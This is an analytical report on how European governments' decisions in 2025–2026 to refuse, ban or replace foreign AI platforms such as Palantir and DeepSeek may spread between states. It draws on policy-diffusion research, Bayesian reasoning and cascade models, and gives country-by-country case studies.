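# How national decisions to drop foreign AI platforms spread between governments

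## What it means to drop a foreign AI platform, and for such decisions to spread

On 28 April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the cyber service of the German armed forces, confirmed that they would not use software from the American company Palantir in their planned cloud and AI project. The German government was considering European suppliers instead, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026).

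Other governments made comparable choices in 2025 and 2026, some about American products and some about Chinese ones. A foreign AI platform is an AI model, data-analysis system or cloud service that a government uses but a company under another state's jurisdiction controls. An exit decision is a government's formal choice to refuse, ban, replace or not renew such a platform. Ministers who announce one often appeal to digital sovereignty, a state's ability to control the technology and data on which it relies. The decisions came close together, which raises the possibility that one government's exit makes the next more likely. Whether it does is a separate question from how much an exit changes in practice, but both answers depend on what counts as leaving.

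### What a government depends on

An official who asks a chatbot to summarise a document relies on several suppliers, most of them out of sight. These suppliers are usually sorted by layer.

| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the calculations that train and run AI models | Nvidia's processors |
| Cloud | Supplies computing power and storage over a network | Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services |
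| Model | Turns a question or other input into text, code or a prediction | OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek's models |
| Data-analysis platform | Joins an agency's databases so that staff can search them together | Palantir's Gotham, ChapsVision's ArgonOS |
| Application | Gives the official a finished tool | DeepSeek's chatbot app |

A government can drop foreign technology at one layer of an AI system and keep it at others. For example, the app from the Chinese developer DeepSeek sends what users type to the company's servers, and a ban on the app stops that. But DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission, so an agency that bans the app could still run the model on its own machines. Similarly, an agency that replaces an American data-analysis platform with a European one may still use American chips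 and an American cloud.

Palantir's products belong to the fourth layer, and most of what they do has little to do with chatbots. A police force might keep arrest records, vehicle registrations and seized phone data in three separate databases, each in its own format. The software connects to all three, matches entries that refer to the same person, car or address, and displays the results as a network of linked objects. An investigator who enters a number plate sees the car's owner, their known addresses and other people recorded at those addresses. Access rules determine which records each officer may open. Language models can be added so that staff can ask questions in ordinary sentences. Euronews (2026), citing local media, reported that some police forces in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia use a limited version of Gotham to investigate serious threats such as terrorist attacks.

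In such an arrangement, the agency still owns its data, but the company controls the software that makes the data usable together, and its engineers sometimes work inside the system. Daum objected to the engineers. He told reporters that his service was interested in what the software could do, but that giving industry staff access to the national database was "simply inconceivable" for the time being. The cybersecurity expert Dennis-Kenji Kipker raised a different concern, telling the German broadcaster DW that Palantir's software is a "black box" whose inner workings the customer cannot inspect (Koschyk and Joslyn, 2026, *Europe's answer to Palantir?*).

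A platform is foreign if the government using it depends on a company from another country, even if the government hosts it. A German agency could run Palantir's Gotham on its own servers and still depend on an American company for updates and the licence. The company need not be American. When France and Germany discussed a European battlefield system in the summer of 2026, German officials feared that Arcadia, the French candidate, would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, according to internal notes described in The Next Web's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. If Germany switched from Palantir to Arcadia, it would be dropping one foreign platform for another.

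### Refusing, banning, lapsing, ordering, completing

Headlines about governments "ditching" a supplier cover decisions that have little in common. The German armed forces, for example, rejected Palantir for a project that was still being planned, so they had no Palantir system in it to remove. A refusal like this prevents a future dependence without ending existing ones, so the same country can reject Palantir at the defence ministry and keep using it in three state police forces.

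A ban on official devices works faster. Australia ordered DeepSeek's products off government systems in February 2025, and such an order can take effect within days because staff who have been using a free chatbot have seldom built anything on it. The ban covers only official use, so citizens, and officials on their own phones, may keep using the service unless the state blocks it for everyone.

Governments can also let a contract run out. This takes no announcement and sometimes no decision that an outsider could date, so these exits are easy to miss in any count. Demands that a government reconsider a contract are easily mistaken for exits. For example, Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push* reports that British lawmakers have urged the National Health Service to reconsider a £330 million agreement with Palantir. London's mayor did block a proposed deal between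 Palantir and the Metropolitan Police, but this was a refusal by a city, not a national government.

In an ordered phase-out, the government commits to a replacement while the old system keeps running. France ordered one in June 2026 for its domestic intelligence agency, with a changeover that would probably take several years, as Landauro reported in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*. The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) describes a looser commitment by the Dutch defence minister to swap Palantir for European providers "when possible", which leaves the timing to the ministry.

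A government has completed its exit only when it no longer uses the foreign platform for the task. In June 2026, France had decided to leave but had not completed its exit.

Some decisions to drop a foreign AI platform are harder to carry out than others, mostly because switching costs differ. A switching cost is the one-off burden of moving from one supplier to another, in money, time, retraining, data conversion and lost performance. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to any investment that a buyer makes in its current seller and would have to make again for a new one. He gives everyday examples, such as changing bank accounts or learning a new software package. An intelligence agency has more to redo, because its analysts have trained on the old system for years and its technicians have fitted records and access rules to it. Lock-in occurs when such costs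 keep a buyer with a supplier that it would not choose afresh. It comes in degrees and is "seldom absolute", according to Farrell and Klemperer (2006) in *Coordination and Lock-In*.

They also distinguish switching costs from network effects. A switching cost arises because a buyer wants its own purchases to work together over time, while a network effect arises because it wants compatibility with other users. An agency that has to convert ten years of its own files faces a switching cost. If leaving would also cut off data sharing with partners abroad who use the same software, the agency faces a network effect too, and its best choice then depends on what those partners do.

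Whether exits appear to spread depends on what is counted. A tally of announcements would include both the Dutch pledge and the Australian ban, and might well look like a wave. Counting only completed exits from large data-analysis platforms would give a much shorter list.

### What it means for a decision to spread

Political scientists call the spread of decisions between governments policy diffusion. The standard definition comes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2006), a paper on why so many countries moved towards privatisation, open capital markets and democracy in the 1980s and 1990s. They write that diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". The influence may pass through international organisations or private actors.

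Against this they set a null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it: governments decide independently of one another, each according to its own circumstances. The difference is one of probabilities. Let A and B be two governments, and let C stand for everything else that bears on B's choice, from its budget and its party politics to events that every government has seen. Diffusion from A to B means that

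P(B leaves | A has left, C) ≠ P(B leaves | A has not left, C)

and under the null hypothesis the two sides are equal. The inequality can run in either direction. If A's replacement software failed during an emergency, B might become less likely to leave, and that too would be diffusion.

C is the hard part. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper that compared marriage customs across many societies, and asked how far the cases were independent, since some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012) begins its history of the subject with this episode. Galton worried that scholars would mistake copies for independent cases. With exits from AI platforms, they are more likely to mistake independent decisions for copies. European governments all saw the United States restrict foreign access to some advanced AI models, and Ynetnews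 reports that their concern about dependence grew afterwards. If five of them had then turned to local suppliers without considering what the others were doing, the result would have looked much like diffusion. An event that affects many governments at once is called a common shock. Simmons and colleagues do not treat shocks and diffusion as mutually exclusive, since a government may react to the event and also watch how its neighbours react.

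The field treats diffusion as a process, not an outcome. The outcome, a growing likeness between countries' policies, is called *convergence*. Gilardi insists on separating the two because diffusion need not end in convergence, and convergence can happen without diffusion. Adoption curves are not enough to establish diffusion either. Many policies follow an S-shape, with a few early adopters, then a rush, then a levelling off, but the shape alone cannot show that the early adopters influenced the rest. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, ask for "demonstrable influence", not just parallel action.

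Clear evidence that one government influenced another is rare, but it sometimes appears in the text of a law. Gilardi retells a case from research on tax blacklists, the lists of foreign countries that a state treats as tax havens. Venezuela copied Mexico's law so closely that the Venezuelan text referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature, and because Mexico had listed Venezuela, Venezuela blacklisted itself.

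### Four routes from one government to the next

Even a proven influence leaves open how it worked. Most researchers sort the possibilities into four mechanisms.

Learning means changing policy because of the results another government has had. Simmons and colleagues would expect measurable success to come before imitation, so learning would appear as a run of exits after one government's replacement system has worked, and a pause after one has failed. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, counts non-technical results too, including how hard a policy was to carry out and whether it won political support.

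Under emulation, a government adopts a policy because its peers regard it as proper, regardless of the measured results. Gilardi suggests that a shift in the burden of proof is a sign of emulation. Here, the burden would shift over time from officials who want to drop Palantir to those who want to keep it. Announcements that a government lacks the means to carry out would also suggest emulation.

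Under competition, other governments' choices change how much a country gains or loses from a policy. A country may cut its corporate tax, for example, because a rival for the same investors has cut its own. With AI platforms, the stakes could be contracts for domestic software firms, or the value of using the same system as an ally. If competition is driving these decisions, a government should respond to its particular rivals and partners, and hardly at all to countries with which it neither competes nor shares data.

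Coercion means that a more powerful state threatens a penalty or offers a reward. Simmons and colleagues say that anyone who alleges coercion must identify the powerful actor, show that it favoured the policy, and trace the channel through which it applied pressure. The governments most dependent on that actor should then be the most likely to comply. Gilardi doubts that coercion counts as diffusion, because it runs from the top down rather than between equals, but he covers it because much of the literature does.

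These boundaries are blurred. Suppose a minister follows France because French intelligence officers must know what they are doing. That could be learning with little effort or a reasonable form of emulation, and Simmons and colleagues concede that the two overlap when governments take cues from a few familiar countries instead of weighing all the evidence. Studies add to the confusion by using the same indicator for different mechanisms. Gilardi reports a review of more than 100 studies in which geographic proximity was used as an indicator of learning 10 times, of emulation 11 times and of competition 3 times. Evidence that a policy had succeeded elsewhere distinguished the mechanisms better, with 18 uses for learning, 3 for emulation and none for competition. A map of neighbouring countries that have turned away from Palantir would therefore be consistent with at least three explanations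 for the spread, and also with no spread at all.

This research is also hard to apply to exits because most of it concerns governments that adopt a policy, with little on those that abandon one. Matthews and Boehmke reviewed 25 years of a leading journal on American state politics and found 79 articles on diffusion or closely related topics. They discuss only two studies of abandoned or reversed policies: one on dam removals, which found that reversals spread more slowly than the original policies had, and Volden (2016), *Failures*, on welfare programmes that states dropped after they had failed elsewhere. Hwang (2021), in *An exploration of the diffusion of policy termination*, makes the same criticism of the field before examining the repeal of state wage laws.

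Of 41 American states that tied university funding to performance, 16 had stopped by 2019. *Goodbye Performance-Based Funding* (2025) found no general tendency for one state's withdrawal to prompt another's, even between neighbours. States did follow others with similar party control, but not states that were richer or spent more generously on higher education.

All of these are American states, which share a constitution and a federal government, and none was trying to leave a foreign supplier. Exits from AI platforms are also hard to classify as abandonment. A ban on DeepSeek's app is a new rule, so it counts as adoption. An agency that replaces Palantir with ChapsVision drops one system and adopts another in the same decision, and a government that watches it may be influenced by either the exit or the replacement.

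## Which governments have adopted, kept or dropped foreign platforms

By early December 2026, several European governments had decided to do without Palantir, but there was no public sign that any of them had finished replacing its software. Meanwhile, Poland became a major new customer, and Britain, the company's largest market outside the United States, kept its two big contracts.

The table lists the main decisions about Palantir by date, including purchases and renewals as well as exits. It leaves out the bans on DeepSeek's chatbot. In the last column, "search" means that a government wants an alternative but has not picked one.

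| Body | Date | Decision | Replacement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish government | 2023 | Signed a €16.5 million contract | None | Kept; no exit announced |
| DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency | December 2025 | Renewed its contract for three years | None | Contract still running |
| German armed forces | 28 April 2026 | Ruled out Palantir for a planned cloud and AI project | European supplier, not yet named | Refusal; choosing from a shortlist in mid-November |
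| BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency | May 2026 | Reportedly picked a rival's product | ChapsVision (French) | Replacement chosen, but unconfirmed |
| London's Metropolitan Police | By mid-2026 | Mayor blocked a proposed deal | None named | Refusal |
| Danish government | By mid-2026 | Reportedly began looking for local software | None named | Search |
| Dutch defence ministry | June 2026 | Set a two-year target for an alternative | Probably several European suppliers | Search; Palantir still in use |
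| DGSI | 16 June 2026 | Prime minister announced a replacement | ChapsVision's ArgonOS | Replacement chosen; no handover date |
| North Rhine-Westphalia police, Germany | November 2026 | Awarded the contract to a rival | Celonis (German) | Replacement chosen |
| Polish defence ministry | 27 November 2026 | Bought battlefield software for five years | None | New adoption |
| Britain's National Health Service | Throughout 2026 | Kept a £330 million contract under review | None | Kept |
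| British defence ministry | Throughout 2026 | Kept a three-year, £240 million contract | None | Kept |

Seven of the twelve entries are exit decisions. Of these, two are refusals, two are searches for a successor, and three are cases where an authority has picked one. Among those three, the BfV has not confirmed its choice and North Rhine-Westphalia is a German state, so France is the only national government in the table that has publicly named a replacement for a Palantir system it was using.

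### Germany

Three German authorities turned away from Palantir in 2026, each for its own purposes. The armed forces were first. In April, Vice Admiral Daum expressed concern that a supplier's staff would gain access to the national database, which could apply equally to engineers from a French or German company. The military's objection seems to have been broader, however, since Desmarais, in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor*, cites a Reuters report that it would not hire any American company for this work.

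In September the German armed forces were surveying offers from 30 companies for an alternative to Palantir's software that would evaluate battlefield data automatically, and they planned to introduce it in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). By mid-November they had cut the field to a handful of products, none of them Palantir's, but had not announced a winner. In *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, a person familiar with the matter said Germany expected the products to fall short of Palantir's capabilities but to be good enough, keep data under national control and deliver about 80% of what the military needs within a year. This is an unusually frank estimate of the performance lost by dropping a platform, but it comes from one unnamed person, and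 the German military has yet to run any of these products in service.

Palantir's ownership worried German politicians too. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius had earlier voiced concern that Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, held a stake in the German drone maker Stark Defence. Digital Today reports that the ministry still approved the drone contract once it had assurances that Thiel would have no managerial or operational control. Such control is harder to rule out when a foreign company has to maintain the software it supplies.

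The BfV's decision is less certain. By 14 May 2026, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcasters NDR and WDR had reported that the agency had chosen a ChapsVision product, according to DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026). Neither the agency nor the company confirmed this. An interior ministry spokesperson said that the choice of software depended on the technology available, with "no focus on a particular manufacturer". Taken at face value, that means the French company won an ordinary competition and was not chosen for its nationality.

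Accounts also differ on whether the BfV already had a Palantir contract. The Star cites a Politico report that ChapsVision would replace the agency's Palantir contract, whereas DW describes a decision not to award Palantir a contract. German security agencies need extensive legal reforms before they can expand their use of such tools, and the Bundestag has the final say on the reforms.

The clearest German exit was at the state level. Schmalenberg, in *Polizeisoftware in NRW*, reported that North Rhine-Westphalia gave its police software contract to the German company Celonis in November 2026. Palantir, the existing supplier, attacked the award and warned of security risks. Bech-Nielsen (2026), in *Tysk politi dropper kontroversiell Palantir- krigsprogramvare*, also describes the state as scrapping Palantir for a domestic supplier. The state's police had a working Palantir system, which they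 now have to replace.

Police in Bavaria and Hesse were still using Gotham in mid-2026, and the main threat to its use there comes from the courts. In 2023 the German Society for Civil Rights, a non-profit group, won a case against Hesse in which the Constitutional Court essentially ruled that indiscriminate automated analysis of data was unconstitutional. Hesse rewrote its law, but the group thought the changes were too weak and filed a new complaint in 2024. It filed another against Bavaria in 2025, and both complaints were still pending in May 2026.

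The objection in these cases is to what the software does, so it would also apply to a European replacement, and some opponents of Palantir would not count a change of supplier as a success. Clara Bünger, who speaks on home affairs for the opposition Left party, told DW that swapping Palantir for ChapsVision was "false marketing", because the real problem was an intelligence agency merging and scanning huge amounts of data.

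### France

France's case is better documented. Palantir began working in the country after the 2015 attack on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris, and the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, used its tools for most of the following decade. The state wanted a French alternative throughout. In 2022 it opened a competition for a tool that could process many different kinds of data. The entrants included ChapsVision and Athea, a joint venture between the French companies Thales and Eviden. But by late 2025 no French candidate had a system ready for operational use, according to The Next Web's *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*. That December Palantir announced that the DGSI had renewed its contract for three years.

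On 16 June 2026, French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that ChapsVision's ArgonOS would take over. "France must have its own tools," he said. Four days earlier, President Trump had restricted foreign access to leading models from the American AI company Anthropic.

The French government did not explain why it renewed Palantir's contract and then reversed course. The Next Web reads the announcement as a judgement that the French product was now good enough to commit to. That would mean either that ArgonOS had improved a great deal in six months or that ministers had lowered their requirements. Pierre Lucotte, deputy chief executive of Palantir France, told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that Palantir had already heard that the next DGSI renewal would go to a French provider. If so, the December contract was a stopgap and Lecornu announced an existing plan, so neither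 change is needed to explain the reversal. If French officials settled on that plan before June, the American restriction on Anthropic's models may explain the timing of the announcement but not the decision itself.

Lucotte also said of the announcement, "They let everyone believe that the contract was ended on the spot." By Palantir's account, the change is years away, because a three-year extension signed in December 2025 would run until about the end of 2028. This is consistent with French reports that the changeover is expected to take several years. The government has not given a handover timetable, and it has not said what the ChapsVision contract is worth or what will happen to the Palantir agreement. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that the DGSI contract alone would be worth at least $100 million.

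ChapsVision, the company taking on this work, is seven years old and has grown by buying 29 other firms, whose products it has combined into its core software. It has also won contracts across French ministries. Its chief executive, Silvano Sansoni, wants to enter other countries by acquisition too, so that the company would be "German in Germany, Italian in Italy".

The DGSI decision was part of a wider French policy. On the same day, Lecornu confirmed that civil servants would get an AI assistant from Mistral, a French developer of AI models. The defence procurement agency is working with several suppliers to build Arcadia, the battlefield system that German officials were wary of. Its deputy head, Alexandre Lahousse, told Reuters the agency planned to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 and to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027. The Next Web reports that Brussels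 refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest. French companies remain free to choose their own suppliers, and Airbus said it was still working with Palantir on aviation software.

### The Netherlands and Denmark

Also in June 2026, Derk Boswijk, the Dutch state secretary for defence, told parliament that a "fully fledged alternative" to Palantir had to be available within two years. He was answering Michelle Jagtenberg, an MP who wanted the government to end the relationship because of what she called the company's "racist and anti-democratic ideology". Boswijk's stated reason was instead to reduce dependence. Parliament had passed a motion in 2025 asking for more independence from the company and for European solutions.

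This search has a deadline, so it is a more serious commitment than a promise to switch "when possible". By November the Dutch military was meeting potential suppliers, and Boswijk expected to need a combination of Dutch and other European companies. He told Reuters that Europe had plenty of knowledge in the field, but that it was "very fragmented".

The Dutch exit would also be modest. The Netherlands has used Palantir since 2010, but Boswijk described that use as very limited, compartmentalised and small in scale. Replacing it should therefore be cheaper than replacing the DGSI's system, but would also reduce dependence less.

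The evidence on Denmark is thin. Desmarais reports that the country had a seven-year deal for two Palantir products, Foundry and the Maven Smart System, and had recently said it would look for local solutions instead. Desmarais's article gives no deadline and names no Danish agency or candidate supplier. Switzerland is often listed with Denmark because it has turned down Palantir at least nine times, but it was rejecting bids, whereas Denmark would be dropping products it had already bought. Until Denmark opens a tender or lets the deal lapse, it has at most started looking for a replacement.

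### Poland

A search for alternatives can also end with a purchase from Palantir. Poland's defence ministry signed a letter of intent with the company in October 2025. In June 2026 the ministry was evaluating European rivals, a person familiar with the process told Bloomberg. ChapsVision said it was in talks with "all the sensitive clients" in the country. A list of governments turning away from Palantir that summer could reasonably have included Poland.

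On 27 November 2026 the Polish ministry signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth about $300 million, for the Maven Smart System. The system combines data from drones, satellites and radars into a single picture of the battlefield, identifies threats and helps commanders decide how to respond. Poland's version will be called Saturn, and the deal is the first concrete result of talks that began in 2023 (Jones, 2026, *Poland signs AI deal with 'controversial' US tech firm Palantir*).

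Compatibility with NATO's systems was a key criterion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026). Some Polish experts also valued software that had been used in combat. Ukraine has used Palantir's software widely since Russia's full-scale invasion. Micha Matlak of the Institute of Innovation and Technology, a Polish think tank, had argued over the summer that Poland "cannot afford to give up tools proven in war conditions". He also thought European countries should develop their own combat management systems.

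The Polish government responded to the worry about dependence. Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz promised that all keys, servers and information would remain the exclusive property of the Polish armed forces, according to The News International's *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (2026). That answers Daum's worry about outsiders reaching the data, but Poland will still depend on Palantir for updates and the licence. Poland is also spending $5.5 billion, about eighteen times the value of the Palantir contract, on its own separate AI, cyber and electronic warfare programme, so a government can evidently pursue digital sovereignty while buying an American platform.

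### Britain, Spain and NATO

British critics of Palantir have been as vocal as any in Europe but have changed little so far. A parliamentary committee called the company's programmes an "unacceptable point of weakness" and asked the government to end the National Health Service contract in 2027 and find a local provider. Chi Onwurah, a member of parliament, made the same case to Bloomberg. On 1 October 2026 protesters gathered outside Palantir's London offices to urge the government to use a break clause in the contract. Ministers have been reviewing the contract, and the clause gives them a date on which they could leave without breaching it.

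The defence contract looks more secure. The ministry agreed to pay £240 million over three years for software to support decisions ranging from strategy to live operations, and it wanted a system compatible with those of NATO and other allies that use Palantir. But some British officials have called for this deal to be re-evaluated too.

The London mayor's veto may not have ended all dealings between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police, since The Star lists London's police among the bodies that have signed deals or memorandums with the company.

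Spain has drawn less attention, perhaps because little has happened there. The government signed its €16.5 million contract in 2023, and Desmarais found little or no large-scale public opposition to the company. On that evidence, Spain should be counted as a continuing customer.

NATO has also chosen Palantir, installing its Maven system at command centres in the Netherlands and Belgium. The purchase took about six months, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, said the alliance bought a product the Americans already used because that was the quickest way to meet an urgent need, and that Palantir had "no real competitor" able to deliver as fast. He accepted that Europeans had reason to worry about dependence, but said those who wanted an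 alternative had to prove they could produce one quickly. A government that refuses Palantir for its own forces may therefore still work with Palantir's software through NATO.

Governments have also made new agreements with American developers of AI models. Britain signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025, both about using the companies' models in public services. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service intended for public employees and designed to run on Microsoft's cloud technology in data centres operated by an SAP subsidiary. Memorandums and launch announcements are weaker commitments than Poland's contract, but they would expand the use of American technology. The German announcement came shortly before the country's armed forces ruled out an American supplier at another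 layer.

### Palantir's replies

Palantir executives have argued that European governments are giving up capability for political reasons. In May, after the reports about the BfV, chief executive Alex Karp told the German tabloid *Bild* that he did not believe Germany could do without his company's expertise, and compared its debate about AI software to talk of witchcraft. After the French announcement, a Palantir executive accused Lecornu of treating security decisions like a "Hollywood spat".

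Karp went further on 27 November, the day Poland signed. He told European journalists that those responsible for the continent's innovation policy either lacked competence or were unwilling to make difficult decisions (Oren, 2026, *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*).

Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so, but people without that interest partly agree. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, said he had not yet found anything else that could combine such diverse data as flexibly. Loïc Mougeolle, who runs Comand AI, a French competitor, acknowledged that European military software was not yet world-class. Richard Barrons, a retired British general, told Bloomberg that it would be "crazy" to exclude Palantir. But Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, called the quality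 of the European products an "open question".

However, many of the governments' worries are about control, which superior software does not resolve. Sylvia said that the European debate had moved on from where data is stored to whether critical systems could be cut off in a crisis with the United States. Lucotte addressed the older concern, saying that Palantir could give the data security guarantees that European officials want and that he did not think "Palantir and sovereignty are incompatible". Such guarantees would not by themselves keep the software running if the US government ordered the company to withdraw it.

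## The view that governments learn from one another's experience

On this view, exits from foreign platforms cluster because each one helps other governments judge whether to leave. A government has to work out how dangerous it is to stay and whether a replacement would work, and both are hard to find out alone. If one country's army has studied who might read its data on an American platform, another army can use the study instead of starting its own. Once an intelligence agency has run a European product for a year, its neighbours can ask what the conversion cost and what stopped working.

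The argument suits this kind of software well, because officials can learn little from a vendor's demonstration about how a data-analysis platform will cope with their agency's real records, and a proper trial takes months or years of staff time. The first government to replace such a system therefore has to work to get information that later ones can obtain with little effort. Some of this information is already emerging, such as the estimate of how far European products would fall short of the German military's needs.

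Learning can also lead a government not to adopt a policy. Henderson's *Theorizing Negative Cases of Policy Transfer and Diffusion through Policy Learning* studies policies that officials considered but did not adopt. Sometimes the officials learned too little or could not apply the lesson. In other cases they learned that the policy was bad. For example, when a mandatory programme of advanced electricity meters failed in Australia, other Australian governments decided against it because of that failure. A government that refuses Palantir after reading another's risk assessment has learned in the same way, even if nobody has yet tested a replacement. But Henderson wants substantial evidence that officials considered the option, preferably from government documents such as surveys of what other jurisdictions have done.

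### Evidence from abandoned welfare policies

The best evidence that governments drop policies because of failures elsewhere is Volden's study of American welfare-to-work programmes. The welfare reforms of 1996 let states experiment with ways of getting recipients into jobs. Volden followed all 50 states from 1997 to 2002 to find out what made them abandon policies.

The method, a paired event-history analysis, estimates the chance that a state that still has a policy will drop it in a given period. Suppose Ohio and Indiana have the same policy. The analysis records whether Indiana's version is failing and whether Ohio then abandons its own. Across many such pairs, it compares how likely states were to drop the policy when their partner's version had failed and when it had not. A policy counted as a failure if it did not get recipients into work, shrink the welfare rolls or reduce poverty.

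The Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures* reports that a policy's failure in one state made another state much more likely to abandon it. The effect was stronger between states with similar ideologies. States more than 70 points apart on the ideology scale were far less likely to learn from each other. Conservative states did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies had failed in liberal states.

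Learning was also more common in states with professional legislatures, where members earned almost $100,000 a year, than in those with citizen legislatures, where they earned less than $10,000. Volden goes further in the Batten School's summary, saying that states learn from failures "only if" their legislatures are highly professional. Most national parliaments in Europe have full-time members, so by this measure European governments should learn fairly well.

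But Volden measured how states responded to a policy's failure, not to another state's decision to drop it. The equivalent here would be a government that dropped Palantir because the software had performed badly elsewhere, and there is little sign of that. Even NATO commanders who accept the worry about dependence rate the product highly. Most European objections concern harm that an American company or the American government might do in future, so other governments have no record of it to study. Data are also scarcer, because intelligence agencies seldom disclose how well their software works, whereas American states report how many people receive welfare.

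### How much an announcement should change a government's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why the difference between a result and an announcement matters. Let W mean that a European replacement is workable, and let E be something another government has done. Then

P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) / [P(E | W) × P(W) + P(E | not W) × P(not W)]

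Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a replacement is workable. Another government then completes a replacement and reports success. The chance of such a report might be 80% if replacements are workable and 30% if they are not, because governments sometimes call a poor system a success. The first government's new estimate is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3), or 53%.

An announcement is much weaker evidence. Ministers have political reasons to promise a domestic replacement whether or not it will work, so the probability of an announcement might be 0.8 if the replacement will work and 0.7 if it won't. All these numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

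| What another government does | Probability if replacements are workable | Probability if they are not | Estimate moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a replacement and reports success | 0.8 | 0.3 | 53% |
| Attempts a replacement and reports failure | 0.2 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Announces that it will replace the platform | 0.8 | 0.7 | 33% |

A government that would leave once it thought success more likely than not should leave after the completed replacement but not after the announcement. Seven announcements would raise its estimate only to 52%, slightly less than one reported success would, assuming the seven governments decided independently. If the later ones were partly following the earlier ones, their announcements would add less.

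### When governments see choices but not results

Governments usually see what others have chosen long before they see how it turned out. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people in this position can end up copying one another on very little information, which they called an informational cascade.

In a simple model, governments decide one after another whether to drop a platform, and dropping it is as likely to be right as wrong. Before deciding, each government makes a confidential evaluation that points to the right choice 70% of the time. It can see earlier governments' choices but not the findings of their evaluations.

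The first government follows its own evaluation and leaves. If the second government's evaluation also favours leaving, it leaves too. If its evaluation favours staying, the evidence is evenly balanced and it has no reason to prefer either choice. If the second government leaves, the third should leave even if its own evaluation favours staying, because the two earlier exits together outweigh one contrary finding. The fourth is in the same position, since the third would have left whatever its evaluation had found. Every later government also leaves, regardless of its own evaluation.

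On these assumptions, about one cascade in four ends in the wrong choice. If 21 governments had pooled their evaluations and gone with the majority, they would have been right more than 95% of the time. Because cascades rest on so little information, one credible published result can reverse them.

The exits from Palantir partly fit the cascade model. Security agencies keep their evaluations secret while ministers announce the decisions, and France has not explained why it changed course. But in a full cascade every government would make the same choice, and Poland bought Palantir's software five months after France announced a replacement for it. The model also depends on the same choice being right for every government, which is doubtful when only some countries are within a few hundred kilometres of a war. A smaller cascade among governments with similar needs remains possible.

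A cascade does not fit the field's usual definition of learning well, because no government in it discovers anything about results. It does show how more governments could drop foreign platforms without anyone learning more about the replacements. The remedy is for governments to share their evaluations as well as their decisions, and in one case an evaluation did become public.

### The Swiss army's assessment

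In June 2024, Louis Mosley, Palantir's head in Europe, approached the chief of the Swiss army, Thomas Süssli, at a security conference in Asia and offered him a live demonstration of the company's products. The army staff then wrote a report of about 20 pages on whether the army could use them. Süssli received the report in early December.

According to *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb* (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), the report called the software's capabilities "impressive" but advised the army to consider alternatives and do without Palantir. The staff warned that the software would make the army more dependent on an American supplier and that Switzerland could lose control of its data. They could not establish who would have access to data shared with Palantir, and thought the American government and its intelligence agencies might be able to see sensitive material.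 They also feared that statistical links could bring innocent people under suspicion.

The staff had not tested the products in depth, and the warning about American access was about a possible leak, not a known one. The Swiss defence ministry later described the wording as a precautionary weighing of risk. The report therefore helps governments see what could go wrong with Palantir, but is much less useful for judging whether they could manage with an alternative.

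The Swiss government did not volunteer the report either. Journalists from the online magazine *Republik* and the research collective WAV filed 59 requests under Switzerland's freedom of information law, asking 41 federal offices for all records that mentioned Palantir. Four offices refused. The journalists published their findings on 8 December 2025, a year after the report had reached Süssli.

Their articles also gave reasons for earlier Swiss refusals, which would be of mixed value to anyone else. The money-laundering reporting office thought it lacked a legal basis for using the software, a question that depends on Swiss law. The health office chose a competitor partly because its press staff considered Palantir too sensitive. In 2020 the arms procurement agency turned down an offer it had invited because the offer missed a mandatory criterion. The agency will not disclose the criterion,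 so other buyers can learn nothing from that refusal.

Palantir says its software makes such a data leak technically impossible. Heise online's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"* reports that Courtney Bowman, who heads the company's privacy and civil liberties department, called the articles "full of distortions" and complained that the army staff had "relied on a limited set of search engine hit sources". Bowman offered no evidence for this. If the complaint is right, however, a foreign ministry that relied on the Swiss report would mostly be relying on other people's published criticism.

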